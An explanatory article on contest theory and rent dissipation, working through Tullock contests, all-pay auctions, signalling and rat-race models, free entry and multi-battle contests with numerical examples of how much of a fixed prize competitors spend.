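# Rat Races and Rent Dissipation: Why Rational Competitors Waste Resources in Contests for Fixed Prizes

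## Fixed prizes, costly effort and the choice of a model

A contest is a competition in which everyone spends effort they can't recover, but only the winner or winners get a prize. Contest theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how much effort people put into contests, who wins, and how much of the prize's value competitors use up trying to win it. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists promotion, litigation, research and development, elections, military conflict and sport among the field's subjects.

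The economists Gordon Tullock, in 1967, and Anne Krueger, in 1974, asked what a society loses when people fight over privileges such as monopolies and import licences. At about the same time, Michael Spence and George Akerlof were studying job markets in which people study or work partly to show employers what they are like. Both lines of work showed that sensible people, each doing the best they can for themselves, can together use up a large part of what they are competing for.

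### Two people and a prize of 100

Suppose two people, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. Each can spend either 0 or 40 to win it, and must choose before seeing what the other does. The higher spender wins. If they spend the same amount, they split the prize or toss a coin for it, so each gets 50 on average. Neither gets their spending back.

| | B spends 0 | B spends 40 |
|---|---|---|
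| **A spends 0** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A spends 40** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B spends nothing, A gets 50 by holding back and 60 by spending 40. If B spends 40, A gets nothing by holding back and 10 by spending the same amount. Whatever B does, A is 10 better off spending. The same is true for B, so both spend. Together they pay 80, and their chances of winning are still even.

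They might foresee this and agree to spend nothing. But the agreement won't hold unless someone can enforce it, because each still gains 10 by breaking it. This is the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

Spending is worthwhile at any price below 50, not just at 40, because it raises a person's chance of winning by one half, which is worth 50. At a price of 49 the two people spend 98 in total, and at 51 they spend nothing. The drop is sudden because they can choose between only two amounts. Real litigants and lobbyists can spend any sum they like, so 41 beats 40, 42 beats 41, and it is no longer obvious where the spending stops. The larger models are designed to work that out.

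### Equilibrium, rent and dissipation

*The theory of contests*, by Corchón, lists five things to specify before computing anything: who the contenders are, what each can do, what the prize is, how their actions determine their chances of winning, and what each action costs. Contest models differ mainly in the rule that turns actions into chances, which economists call the contest success function. In the example, the rule is that the higher spender wins and ties split.

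A competitor's best response is the action that gives them the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. For A, spending 40 is the best response to both of B's choices, but more often the best response depends on how much the rival spends. When a rival who spends very little spends slightly more, the best response can be to spend slightly more too, but when the rival spends a great deal, it can be to cut back or give up. Kirkegaard (2023), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, describes the responses in Tullock's contest as hump-shaped for this reason.

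In a Nash equilibrium, everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing their action alone. The equilibrium is symmetric when identical competitors also follow the same strategy, as A and B do when both spend 40. A and B would both gain by changing together, but spending 40 each is still an equilibrium because neither would gain by changing alone.

People compete for the rent, which is the value of the prize above what its winner would earn without it. If a post pays 90,000 a year and a candidate's next best job pays 70,000 but is otherwise alike, the rent is 20,000 a year. An analyst who treats the full 90,000 as the prize will badly overestimate what the candidate would sacrifice to get it. In politics the typical rent is a privilege that a government grants, but *Rent Seeking*, a working paper on the social cost of such privileges, also finds contestable rents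 in universities.

The dissipation rate is the total cost of all competitors' effort divided by the value of the prize. In the example it is 80/100, or 0.8. Early estimates of the cost of rent seeking assumed a rate of 1, meaning that competitors use up the whole rent. But the rate can differ from 1, and it can change with the size of the prize. In Tullock's contest, if each unit of effort costs the same as the last, the rate does not depend on the size of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives a model with many competitors in which the cost of effort grows with its square. In that model the rate rises in proportion to the prize, so doubling the prize quadruples total spending.

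The same formula gives a rate above 1 once the award is large enough, but that result is somewhat suspect. A competitor who can stay out for free never has to accept an expected loss, so people who judge their chances correctly cannot, on average, spend more than the prize is worth. A rate above 1 may mean that the competitors could not stay out, or that the formula no longer describes their best choice when the award is that large.

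A high dissipation rate also does not prove waste, because the rate measures what competitors spend and leaves out anything useful they produce while competing. In Corchón's examples, someone concerned with social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise a contest in research and development.

### Why nobody counts the rival's loss

A's decision to spend 40 raises A's payoff by 10 and lowers B's by 50, from 50 to 0 if B has held back and from 60 to 10 if B has spent. Together they are 40 worse off, which is the amount A spent. The prize does not grow, so A's spending only moves half of the prize's expected value from B to A.

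The same thing happens in any contest for a fixed prize. The chances of winning add up to one, so one competitor can improve their chance only by reducing someone else's. Each competitor weighs their own improvement against their own effort, and leaves out the harm to rivals because they don't bear it themselves. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and the usual example is a factory's smoke. In a contest, every competitor both causes the harm and suffers it.

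A and B know the rules and the payoffs, and can work out in advance that they will finish with 10 each, but spending is still the right choice for each of them. Real people may spend even more because they are overconfident or like winning for its own sake. Explaining the situation to the competitors will not help much, because they may well understand it already.

The effort can also be useful. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, studies education that makes people more productive. Part of the return to skill comes from what a person can do, and the rest from being ahead of the average, which helps them capture a share of monopoly profits. Each student takes the average skill of the population as given, although all of them together determine it. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year of study would raise one student's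 expected pay by 10,000 if nobody else took it, and that 60% of the return comes from productivity. If everybody takes the year, each gains only about 6,000. If the year costs 8,000, each student has good reason to enrol, but all of them end up about 2,000 worse off. Kuhle shows that people in this position invest too much whenever some, but not all, of the return comes from outcompeting others.

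Identical competitors would all gain from a ban on the contest, as Corchón points out, because their spending leaves their odds unchanged. Unequal competitors may disagree about a ban. Suppose the prize is worth 300 to one side and 100 to the other, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. By Corchón's formula, the side that values the prize more can expect about 169 from the contest after costs, compared with 150 from a coin toss. The other side can expect about 6 instead of 50. Once one side values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other, it prefers the contest to a coin toss. Proposals to abolish a contest are therefore likely to meet some rational opposition.

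### When effort reveals something hidden

So far A and B have known everything about each other, but competitors often don't. A competitor's type is a hidden characteristic, such as ability, willingness to work, or how much they can afford to spend. In many contests, types matter because rivals have to guess how hard the others will try. In the job market, they also matter because the employer would pay to know them.

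A signal is a visible, costly action from which others infer a competitor's type. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) reserved the word for characteristics people can change, with education as the main case, and used "index" for those they cannot change at will, such as age. A signal can separate people only if it costs less for those who have the quality the employer wants. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence included time and psychological costs, so a course with the same fee for everyone can still work as a signal if weaker students struggle more with it.

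In a separating equilibrium, different types choose different signals, so the signal reveals the type. *Education as advertisement* (Ishida, 2004) describes the standard case, in which only the worker knows their productivity and costly education makes it credible to the employer. Pooling means treating different types alike because they send the same signal or receive the same grade. Suppose half the workers are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. If nobody signals, the employer can only pay everyone the average, 1.5. If the more productive half separates itself by signaling, the other workers' pay drops to 1.

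So there is an externality here too, although the number of well-paid jobs isn't fixed. Each member of the less productive group loses 0.5 because the more productive group signals. Members of the more productive group can gain or lose, depending on what the signal costs them.

### Choosing a model

Four questions do most of the work in fitting a model to a real competition.

| Question | If yes, start with |
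|---|---|
| Does luck partly decide the winner? | Tullock contest |
| Does the highest effort win for certain? | All-pay auction |
| Do others read the effort as a sign of something hidden? | Signalling model |
| Does an employer sort workers by the conditions they accept? | Rat-race model |

*Contest Theory*, a review article, identifies two ways luck can affect a contest. The work may turn out better or worse than the effort behind it, or the judges may misread its quality. A grant round usually has both. If someone who clearly put in less effort than the favourite could still win fairly, the Tullock contest is the natural model to start with. In it, a competitor's chance of winning is their effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of all competitors' efforts raised to the same power. The value of r measures how strongly the outcome depends on effort. At r = 0 the contest is a lottery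 with equal chances, and as r rises, the competitor who puts in the most effort becomes more likely to win.

The rank-order tournament is a closely related model, though *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) treats it as a separate branch of the literature. In a tournament, the prize goes to the highest output, which is usually effort plus a random term. This model suits a sales competition where the analyst has output figures and some idea of how much they fluctuate. When the only question is how much people will spend on a fixed prize, a Tullock contest is often enough.

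In an all-pay auction the highest effort wins for certain and the losers also pay. Few real competitions fit this exactly. One that does is an official who keeps every bribe and favours the largest, and a points scheme with a published formula roughly fits too. The all-pay auction is a fair approximation of an entrance exam if candidates differ widely in preparation and a good or bad day moves the result by only a mark or two. If hundreds of well-prepared candidates are bunched around the cut-off, the Tullock contest fits better, because a mark or two then decides who gets in. The choice of model affects the calculation because an all-pay auction has no equilibrium in which everyone's effort is fixed. Somebody can always do better by slightly exceeding a rival's effort or by dropping out, so in equilibrium competitors must randomise their efforts.

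One way to test for signalling is to suppose that everyone's type became visible. A firm lobbying for a licence would continue, because it could still win the licence, but a student taking a difficult course only to impress employers would stop. The part of the effort that would disappear belongs in a signalling model, and the rest may be training, which has value in itself, or an ordinary contest.

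The rat-race model resembles Spence's model and is often confused with it. In Spence's model, workers choose how much education to get, and employers draw conclusions about them from that choice. In a rat race, the employer offers jobs with particular hours and pay, and workers reveal their type by the conditions they are willing to accept. Unlike a pure signal, the hours also produce something. Akerlof (1976) set out the rat-race model in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*. The opening of the essay, which was reprinted as a book chapter, explains his wider theme that people judge one another by a few easily observed characteristics because full information is expensive, and that this distorts behaviour. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied the idea to large law firms, which consider billable hours when choosing which junior lawyers to promote to partner.

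Promotion is probably the hardest case to classify, since a law firm could be running a contest, a rat race or some of each. One test is whether the firm would make an extra partner if one more junior lawyer turned out to be excellent. If it would, the number of places isn't fixed, so one lawyer's promotion doesn't take a place from another, and the long hours serve to sort people. If the firm has three places regardless, the lawyers are also competing with each other for them, and a model that omits this competition will leave part of the effort unexplained.

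The table leaves out timing. In the simplest versions of the Tullock contest and the all-pay auction, competitors choose their efforts simultaneously, or at least without seeing what the others have done. With two competitors in a Tullock contest, moving in turn gives the same result, but with more than two, timing can matter a lot. *Optimal Sequential Contests* shows that when competitors move one after another and can see the earlier efforts, a small number of them is enough to use up almost the whole rent. A lobbying fight in which every firm's spending is public as it happens may therefore be more wasteful than a model with simultaneous choices predicts.

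## Calculating the waste when effort raises the odds of winning

In a Tullock contest, putting in more effort than a rival makes a win more likely but never certain. If two competitors put in efforts x and y, the odds in favour of the first are (x/y)ʳ to 1. We can roughly estimate r from how often someone would win with twice the effort of an equally able rival. If they would win two times in three, r is 1. If they would win four times in five, r is 2, and if they would win only about 59% of the time, r is 0.5.

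Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so measuring them in hours or minutes gives the same chances of winning. Corchón reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that the Tullock formula follows from this property and five others. Most of the five are hard to dispute, such as the property that more effort raises a competitor's own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's. The debatable one is that when a competitor leaves, the relative chances of the others stay the same. Corchón's counterexample is a league of three teams. Team 1 does better than team 2 when they meet, team 2 always beats team 3, and team 3 beats team 1 in half of all seasons. Teams 1 and 2 then each win the league half the time, but if team 3 withdraws, team 1 always wins. The Tullock formula is therefore a poor description of contests in which three or more competitors meet in pairs like this.

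### Solving for the equilibrium

Suppose n identical competitors want a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs 1. One of them spends x. Let B stand for the sum of the rivals' efforts, each raised to the power r. The competitor wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + B) and pays x either way, so the expected payoff is

V · xʳ/(xʳ + B) − x.

A little more effort is worth making as long as it adds more to the expected prize than it costs. At the best level the two are equal, which gives the first-order condition:

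V · r · xʳ⁻¹ · B/(xʳ + B)² = 1.

In a symmetric equilibrium each rival also spends x, so B = (n − 1)xʳ. Substituting this into the condition gives r(n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1. Each competitor therefore spends r(n − 1)V/n², together they spend r(n − 1)V/n, and the dissipation rate is r(n − 1)/n.

The analyst first finds the x that is best for each competitor, taking the rivals' efforts as given, and then sets all the efforts equal. If the analyst set them equal first, each competitor's chance of winning would be 1/n at any level of effort, and the best effort would wrongly appear to be zero.

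With a prize of 100 and r = 1, the results are:

| Competitors | Effort each | Total effort | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

To check the first row, suppose the rival spends 25. Spending 25 as well gives an expected payoff of 25, compared with 24.4 for spending 20 and 24.5 for spending 30. As the number of competitors grows, each spends less but the total rises. In a very large field, the rate is close to r. With r = 0.5, a fixed number of competitors never spend more than half the prize in total, however large that number is.

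The first-order condition also gives the size of the harm to rivals. When five competitors each spend 16, a small increase by one of them raises that person's expected prize by 1 per unit of effort and lowers each of the four rivals' by 0.25, a total of 1. Since each unit of effort costs 1, the spender breaks even on the last unit while the group as a whole loses 1. The group also loses 1 on every earlier unit, although the spender profits from those.

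Competitors don't use up the whole prize because they profit on the units they spend before the last one. Early work assumed a dissipation rate of 1, meaning that total spending equals the prize. Tullock (2008), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, first published in 1980, objected that average cost and marginal cost are not necessarily the same. When two competitors seek a prize of 100, each spends 25 for an expected prize of 50, an average return of 2 per unit. The last unit returns only 1, so both stop there, having spent half the prize between them.

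Unequal competitors generally waste less. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, work out the case of two people with r = 1 when one person's effort counts for more. If it counts three times as much, perhaps because of a better reputation, each spends 18.75 and the total drops from 50 to 37.5. If a single favourite has the same threefold advantage over a growing crowd of ordinary competitors, the total levels off at about 56. But if many competitors are as strong as the favourite, the weaker ones drop out and the total climbs towards 100.

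### When the formula predicts spending above the prize

At r = 3, with two competitors and a prize of 100, the formula gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total. Tullock took this possibility seriously and kept returning to it through the 1980s, because it would mean that competitors can together waste more than the prize is worth.

But spending 75 for an even chance of winning 100 means an expected loss of 25, and anyone can get 0 by spending nothing. The first-order condition only finds a level from which small changes don't help. Against a rival who spends 75, for example, spending 70 or 80 is slightly worse than spending 75. When r is above 1, the first few units of effort add almost nothing to the chance of winning, so the payoff falls at first, then climbs to a peak and falls again. The peak is the best choice only if the payoff there is at least zero.

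Under the formula, each competitor's expected payoff is V[n − r(n − 1)]/n². This is zero or more only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two competitors, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten, so a value of r that works for two competitors may be too high for ten. Above the limit, there is no symmetric equilibrium in which everyone spends a fixed amount. The formula gives a dissipation rate of exactly 1 at the limit, so any result above 1 means the formula has been used outside its range.

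At r = 3, one of the two competitors giving up isn't an equilibrium either. If A spends nothing, B will cut back to almost nothing, and then A can come back in and win cheaply. As late as 2001, Tullock wrote in his *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the problem that his model has "no real equilibrium". In the same volume, Lockard and Tullock wrote in *Efficient Rent-Seeking* that they believed in "a logical solution, even if we do not know what it is".

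Baye, Kovenock and de Vries had published a solution seven years earlier, in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (1994), by letting competitors randomise. They restrict spending to whole units, so that each competitor has a finite list of options. Such a contest always has an equilibrium in which both competitors use the same probabilities to choose among the options. Every amount that a competitor sometimes spends must give the same expected payoff, because otherwise they would drop the worse ones. These conditions are enough to work out the probabilities.

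When r = 3 and the prize is 3 units, each competitor in equilibrium spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. All three choices have an expected payoff of 3/14. Together the competitors spend 18/7 on average, or about 86% of the prize, whereas the formula would give 150%. With probability 9/49, both spend 2, and their total of 4 exceeds the prize. Competitors who make no mistake can therefore overspend in a particular contest, but not on average.

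Average total spending never exceeds the prize. Each competitor can choose to spend nothing, so neither expects a loss, and the sum of their expected payoffs can't be negative. Somebody always wins the prize, so that sum equals the prize minus the expected total spending. Expected total spending therefore can't be larger than the prize. The argument doesn't depend on the exact success function.

Baye and colleagues also show that when r is above 2 and the prize is worth Q units, with Q greater than 2, the rate in a symmetric equilibrium is at least 1 − 2/Q. For a prize of 80 units, the minimum is 97.5%, and as the units get smaller, the rate approaches 1. Two competitors who can spend any amount therefore use up r/2 of the prize when r is 2 or less, and all of it when r is higher. As r grows without limit, luck disappears and the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

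In an experiment with r = 3, the economists Millner and Pratt found that their subjects spent 84% of the prize, and compared this with a prediction of 150%. The correct prediction was between 97.5% and 100%, so most of the apparent gap between theory and behaviour came from using the wrong formula. The corrected comparison is still slightly inexact, because the subjects could add to their spending over a short period instead of choosing once.

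### Effort that gets more expensive

The tenth hour of work in a day often costs more than the first. Suppose that effort x costs x^γ, with γ > 1, and that r = 1. One more unit of effort still adds (n − 1)V/(n²x) to the expected prize, but it now costs γx^(γ − 1). Setting the two equal and solving for x^γ gives each competitor's cost, (n − 1)V/(γn²). The dissipation rate is therefore (1/γ)(n − 1)/n. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) gives the general rule, which is to divide the usual rate by the elasticity of cost, the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1%.

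With γ = 2 and a prize of 100, the total cost is 25 for two competitors, 40 for five and 45 for ten, half of what it was before. The total falls because competitors stop when the last hour costs as much as it brings in, and every earlier hour costs less. For other values of r, the rate is (r/γ)(n − 1)/n, and the formula holds as long as r/γ is at most n/(n − 1). For two competitors that limit is 2, so the formula holds with r = 3 and γ = 2, giving a rate of 0.75, but not with r = 3 and constant costs.

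The model with many competitors in *Success functions in large contests* also has squared costs. Performance is effort plus luck, and the best-performing fraction k of the population wins a prize of V each. If effort e costs Ae², the paper's formula for the ratio of total effort costs to total prize value is Vf²/(4Ak), where f is the density of luck at the threshold for winning and is higher when more people are close to that threshold. The ratio is more than 1 when the prize is big enough, so the paper concludes that competitors can spend more than the prizes are worth.

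But that conclusion cannot hold, because the same paper lets people stay out at no cost. Suppose half the competitors win, luck follows a standard normal distribution and A = 1. With a prize of 20, the formula implies that everyone bears a cost of 15.9 for an expected prize of 10. Each of them would do better to stay out, so this cannot be an equilibrium. Treating it as one repeats Tullock's mistake at r = 3 in a different model. The paper proves its formula only when costs rise steeply enough relative to the prize, which in this example means a prize below about 8.3 and a rate below about 0.66. The formula may hold for somewhat larger prizes, but it must fail by the time the rate passes 1, at a prize of about 12.6.

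Spending can exceed the prize in money terms, though, if competitors divide the prize between them and value the first dollar more than later ones. Suppose two people compete for shares of a sum, and each values a share of z dollars at 10 times the square root of z. If they divide 2 dollars, each spends 2.50, so the dissipation rate is 2.5. This is rational because the one dollar each receives is worth 10 to them. If they divide 200 dollars, each spends 25 and the rate is 0.25. Dickson and colleagues suggest this partly explains why people in laboratory contests, where the stakes are small, often spend more than the standard formula predicts. They propose measuring the loss as a share of the value competitors would have enjoyed if they had divided the prize without a contest. By that measure, both contests waste a quarter of the value, and no equilibrium wastes more than all of it.

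### Free entry

So far the number of competitors has been fixed. In many contests people decide whether to compete, and entering means giving something up, such as a week spent on an application or the income from another job. Newcomers keep entering as long as their expected payoff covers what they give up. With r = 1, each of n competitors can expect V/n² after subtracting their spending on effort. If the prize is 100 and entry costs 1, entry stops when 100/n² = 1, which is at ten competitors. In total they spend 90 on effort and 10 on entry, which equals the whole prize.

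If entry costs 4 instead, only five people compete. They spend 80 on effort and 20 on entry, and again nothing is left.

Making the contest more random doesn't prevent the waste either. With r = 0.5 and an entry cost of 1, fifty people enter. They spend 49 on effort and 50 on entry, which together use up 99 of the prize's value of 100. An organiser who looked only at effort would think that the added randomness had cut the waste almost in half.

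Cornes and Hartley prove this more generally for r up to 1. In their model, people decide one after another whether to pay a non-refundable entry cost, and those who pay then compete. Total spending can't exceed the prize, because nobody enters at an expected loss. When the entry cost is low, total spending can't fall far short of the prize either, because another person would then join. As the entry cost falls towards zero, the rate approaches 1.

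When entry is expensive, the result is less exact, but ignoring the entry cost causes a larger error. An analyst who sees two competitors with r = 1 and ignores the entry cost computes a rate of 50%. The entry cost must be at most 25% of the prize, or the second competitor would have stayed out, and more than about 11%, or a third would have joined. The true rate is therefore between 72% and 100%. With four competitors, the computed rate is 75% and the true rate is at least 91%. A small field is weak evidence of small waste, because a high entry cost may have kept others out.

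When r is above 1, competitors can stop entering even if entry is free. An early paper by Corcoran set the expected payoff in the standard formula to zero, which gives n = r/(r − 1). At r = 1.5 that means three competitors, who spend 33.3 each and together use up the full value of the prize. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, point out that this calculation makes sense only for r between 1 and 2. Their own model has a fixed pool of potential competitors, each of whom enters with some probability, and that probability settles where the expected payoff from entering is zero.

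For example, two people could each pay 40 to enter a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100. Someone who enters alone wins with almost no effort and gains 60. If both enter, each expects 25 from the contest after the cost of effort, and so is 15 worse off after paying to enter. If they can't coordinate, each enters at random with probability 0.8, which makes entering and staying out equally good. In 64% of cases both enter and spend 130 between them, including entry fees, and in 4% neither does and the prize goes unclaimed. On average they spend a total of 96, equal to the average value of the prize they collect. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their entrants need to know a good deal about how many others might compete. They mention the California gold rush as a case where nobody could know this and people invested too much as a result.

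### Contests fought over several battles

In some contests, such as long patent disputes and American presidential primaries, competitors see who won each round before they spend again. The one-round formula doesn't apply directly to these contests, because what a competitor stands to gain from a round depends on who is ahead.

Suppose the first side to win two battles gets a prize of 100, with r = 1 in each battle. We can solve this by working backwards from the third battle. If it happens, it is an ordinary contest for 100, so each side spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. In the second battle, the leader gets 100 if it wins and a position worth 25 if it loses, so it is playing for the difference of 75. The follower gets a position worth 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it is playing for 25. The leader spends about 14, the follower spends about 5, and the leader wins three times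 in four. In the first battle, both sides are playing for the difference between leading, worth 67.2, and trailing, worth 1.6, so each spends 16.4. Together they spend 64.1 on average over the whole contest, compared with 50 in a single battle.

Total spending falls from about 33 in the first battle to about 19 in the second. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The side that is behind expects to gain little, so it spends less, which lets the leader spend less too.

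Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, prove that no contest of this kind that can end after a finite number of battles uses up the whole prize. Let L be the smallest number of battles that can decide the contest, and let φ be the share of the stakes that each side keeps, net of its effort, in a single even battle. The dissipation rate is always below 1 − φᴸ. In a Tullock battle with r no higher than 1, φ is 1/2 − r/4. At r = 1, φ is 1/4, so the ceiling is 15/16 for a best-of-three contest and 63/64 for a best-of-five. The best-of-three example, at 64%, is far below its ceiling, so the bound is a poor estimate of actual spending.

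The ceiling approaches 1 as L grows, but a very long contest need not use up nearly everything. Deng and colleagues show that in a tug-of-war, where a side must get a certain number of wins ahead, the rate stays below a fixed level less than 1, however large the required lead. The same is true of best-of-K contests. In both, only the number of wins on each side matters, not their order, so an early win keeps its value for the rest of the contest and the side that is behind eventually gives up.

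The result changes if a lead can disappear. If the prize goes to the first side to win two battles in a row, a single loss erases the leader's advantage. With r = 1, the competitors now spend about 68% of the prize instead of 64%, even though two wins can still be enough. As the required run of wins gets longer, spending approaches the full value of the prize. It also does so in a tug-of-war with a long rope if the score has a fixed chance of resetting to zero after every battle. Deng and colleagues compare this to markets in which a new technology cancels the leading firm's advantage, as digital imaging did to Kodak's in film. Estimating the waste in a long rivalry therefore requires knowing how much of an early lead survives a later defeat, as well as how many rounds are likely.

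## Calculating the waste when the highest effort always wins

Without luck, a Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction, which is easier to solve directly.

Suppose two firms want a licence worth 100 to each of them. The official who grants it chooses the firm that pays the larger bribe, and keeps both bribes. Each firm knows what the licence is worth to the other, but has to pay before seeing the other's bribe.

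### No fixed amount is safe

Each firm wants to spend slightly more than the other. But as the amounts get close to 100, winning is hardly worth the cost, and a firm that expects to be outbid does better to spend nothing. Its rival can then win with a bribe of 1, but a bribe of 2 would beat that, so the amounts start rising again.

Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, prove that this happens with any number of competitors. No list of fixed efforts is an equilibrium, because somebody always wants to change. Anyone who spends something, but less than the highest amount, is certain to lose and should spend nothing. If only one competitor spends the highest amount, that competitor could spend slightly less and still win. If several tie for the highest, each should spend slightly more, or drop out if the amount is already close to the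 value of the prize. If nobody spends anything, any competitor could win with a tiny effort.

### Solving for the mixed strategy

Competitors therefore have to randomise their efforts, which economists call using a mixed strategy. As in the Tullock contest with r = 3, every effort that a competitor sometimes chooses must have the same expected payoff.

With equal competitors, that payoff is zero. They can't all choose the same amount with positive probability, because each would then gain by choosing slightly more. In the symmetric equilibrium, ties therefore almost never happen, and someone who spends close to nothing almost always loses. The payoff from such a small effort is about zero, so the payoff from every other effort that competitors use must be zero too.

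Let F(x) be the probability that a competitor spends x or less. Against one rival, an effort of x wins with probability F(x), so the condition is

V · F(x) − x = 0, which gives F(x) = x/V.

Each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and V. If the licence is worth 100, a bribe of 30 wins 30% of the time and brings in 30 on average, which is what it costs. A bribe of 80 wins 80% of the time and also breaks even. Each firm spends 50 on average, so together they spend 100.

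With n competitors, an effort of x has to beat n − 1 rivals. The condition becomes V · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x = 0, so

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)).

We can find the expected total without any further calculation. Somebody wins the prize, and everyone's expected payoff is zero, so their expected spending must add up to V. Each competitor spends V/n on average. For a prize of 100:

| Competitors | Average effort each | Median effort each | Chance that a given competitor spends over 50 | Expected total |
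|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25 | 29% | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.3 | 16% | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 7% | 100 |

In a field of ten, each competitor has an even chance of spending less than 0.2, and most of the total effort comes from the few who try hard. Someone who interviewed a typical participant would conclude that the contest wasted little. Identical competitors also choose widely different efforts, so a wide spread of effort doesn't show that some competitors are more able or want the prize more.

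Real firms don't set their lobbying budgets at random, but the model only requires that their rivals can't predict their spending. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) note in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that many models in which competitors are slightly uncertain about each other, or about the outcome, approach the all-pay auction as the uncertainty disappears.

### When the total exceeds the prize

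The two firms' total spending can be anything from 0 to 200. It is above 100 half the time, and above 150 one time in eight. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1999) shows that the chance of the total exceeding the prize falls only from 0.50 with two competitors to 0.44 as the number of competitors grows without limit.

The average total is still 100, so a single lobbying fight that cost 150 would not be evidence that the firms had miscalculated, but an average of 150 over many similar fights would be.

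When the highest effort always wins, no single competitor spends more than the prize is worth. A competitor can spend more than that in a war of attrition, such as a long strike, where the side that holds out longest wins and both sides stop spending when one gives up. Hillman and Samet point out that equal competitors in a war of attrition also use up the whole prize on average. The spending is spread differently in the two models, but an analyst who needs only the expected total can use either.

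### Two equal competitors are enough

The early estimates that treated the whole rent as lost assumed that many competitors would pursue it. The economist Franklin Fisher objected in 1985 that this assumption often fails. Only a few firms may have the connections or political position to compete for a privilege, in which case part of the rent might not be lost.

Hillman and Samet showed that even two equal competitors in an all-pay auction spend the whole prize on average, just as ten would. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, two competitors spend only half of it. A small lead in a Tullock contest improves the odds only slightly, but in an all-pay auction it wins the whole prize, so one equal rival is enough to remove all expected profit.

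This calculation applies only when one competitor takes the entire prize, as usually happens with a broadcasting licence. Hillman and Samet exclude political compromises, where a little more pressure from one group moves the policy a little in its direction. Tariff rates are often set this way.

Spending also falls short of the full prize if competitors must spend some minimum amount to take part. Suppose the minimum is 30 and the prize is 100. With two competitors, each stays out with probability 0.3, so the prize goes unclaimed 9% of the time and total spending averages 91. Adding competitors makes each one so much more likely to stay out that the chance of nobody competing rises. Average total spending therefore falls to about 74 with ten competitors and approaches 70 as the number grows. The average value of the prize awarded falls by the same amount, so it still equals average spending.

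Risk aversion also lowers spending, and this time the competitors keep some of the savings. Suppose each of them would accept a guaranteed 38 in place of a 50% chance of 100, and is equally cautious at every level of wealth. By Hillman and Samet's formula, two such people spend about 84 in total on average, and a very large number of them spend about 78. They still don't feel better off, because the money they keep only compensates them for the risk.

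### When one side has more to gain

Now suppose the licence is worth 100 to firm A but only 50 to firm B. B will never spend more than 50, so A can guarantee a profit of about 50 by spending just over 50. A won't spend any amount that gives it a lower expected profit. It will therefore spend close to nothing only if doing so wins about half the time, which means B must spend nothing half the time.

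A can't expect more than 50 either. If it never spent more than 45, B could spend 46 and be sure of a profit, and would have no reason to stay out. B's expected payoff is therefore zero. The conditions for the two firms are:

- For A: 100 · F_B(x) − x = 50, so F_B(x) = (50 + x)/100.
- For B: 50 · F_A(x) − x = 0, so F_A(x) = x/50.

A is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 50, and spends 25 on average. B spends nothing half the time and is otherwise equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 50, so it spends 12.5 on average. Their expected total spending is 37.5.

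Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, find each side's average spending by subtracting its expected payoff from the expected value of what it wins. A wins three times in four, which is worth 75, and keeps 50, so it must spend 25. B wins one time in four, which is worth 12.5 to it, and keeps nothing, so it spends 12.5. In general, if the valuations are v₁ and v₂ and v₁ is higher, the favourite spends v₂/2 on average and the weaker side spends v₂²/(2v₁). The expected total is

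v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁).

The next table keeps the favourite's valuation at 100. Its last column uses the formula from *Rent Seeking* for total effort in a Tullock contest with r = 1, which is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).

| Weaker side's valuation | Weaker side spends nothing | Favourite wins | Total, all-pay auction | Total, Tullock contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 90 | 10% | 55% | 85.5 | 47.4 |
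| 50 | 50% | 75% | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 80% | 90% | 12 | 16.7 |

A strong favourite lowers total spending through the discouragement effect, as an early lead does in a contest with several battles. The weaker side often gives up altogether, so the favourite has little to beat. If the licence became worth 500 to A and stayed at 50 for B, A's average spending would still be 25, but B's would fall to 2.5. Total spending can therefore fall when the prize becomes more valuable to the favourite.

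Contests waste the most when the competitors are nearly equal. Removing luck doubles the spending when the two sides are equal, but lowers it when the favourite values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does. Whether a more precise exam or scoring formula will increase the waste therefore depends on how evenly matched the leading candidates are.

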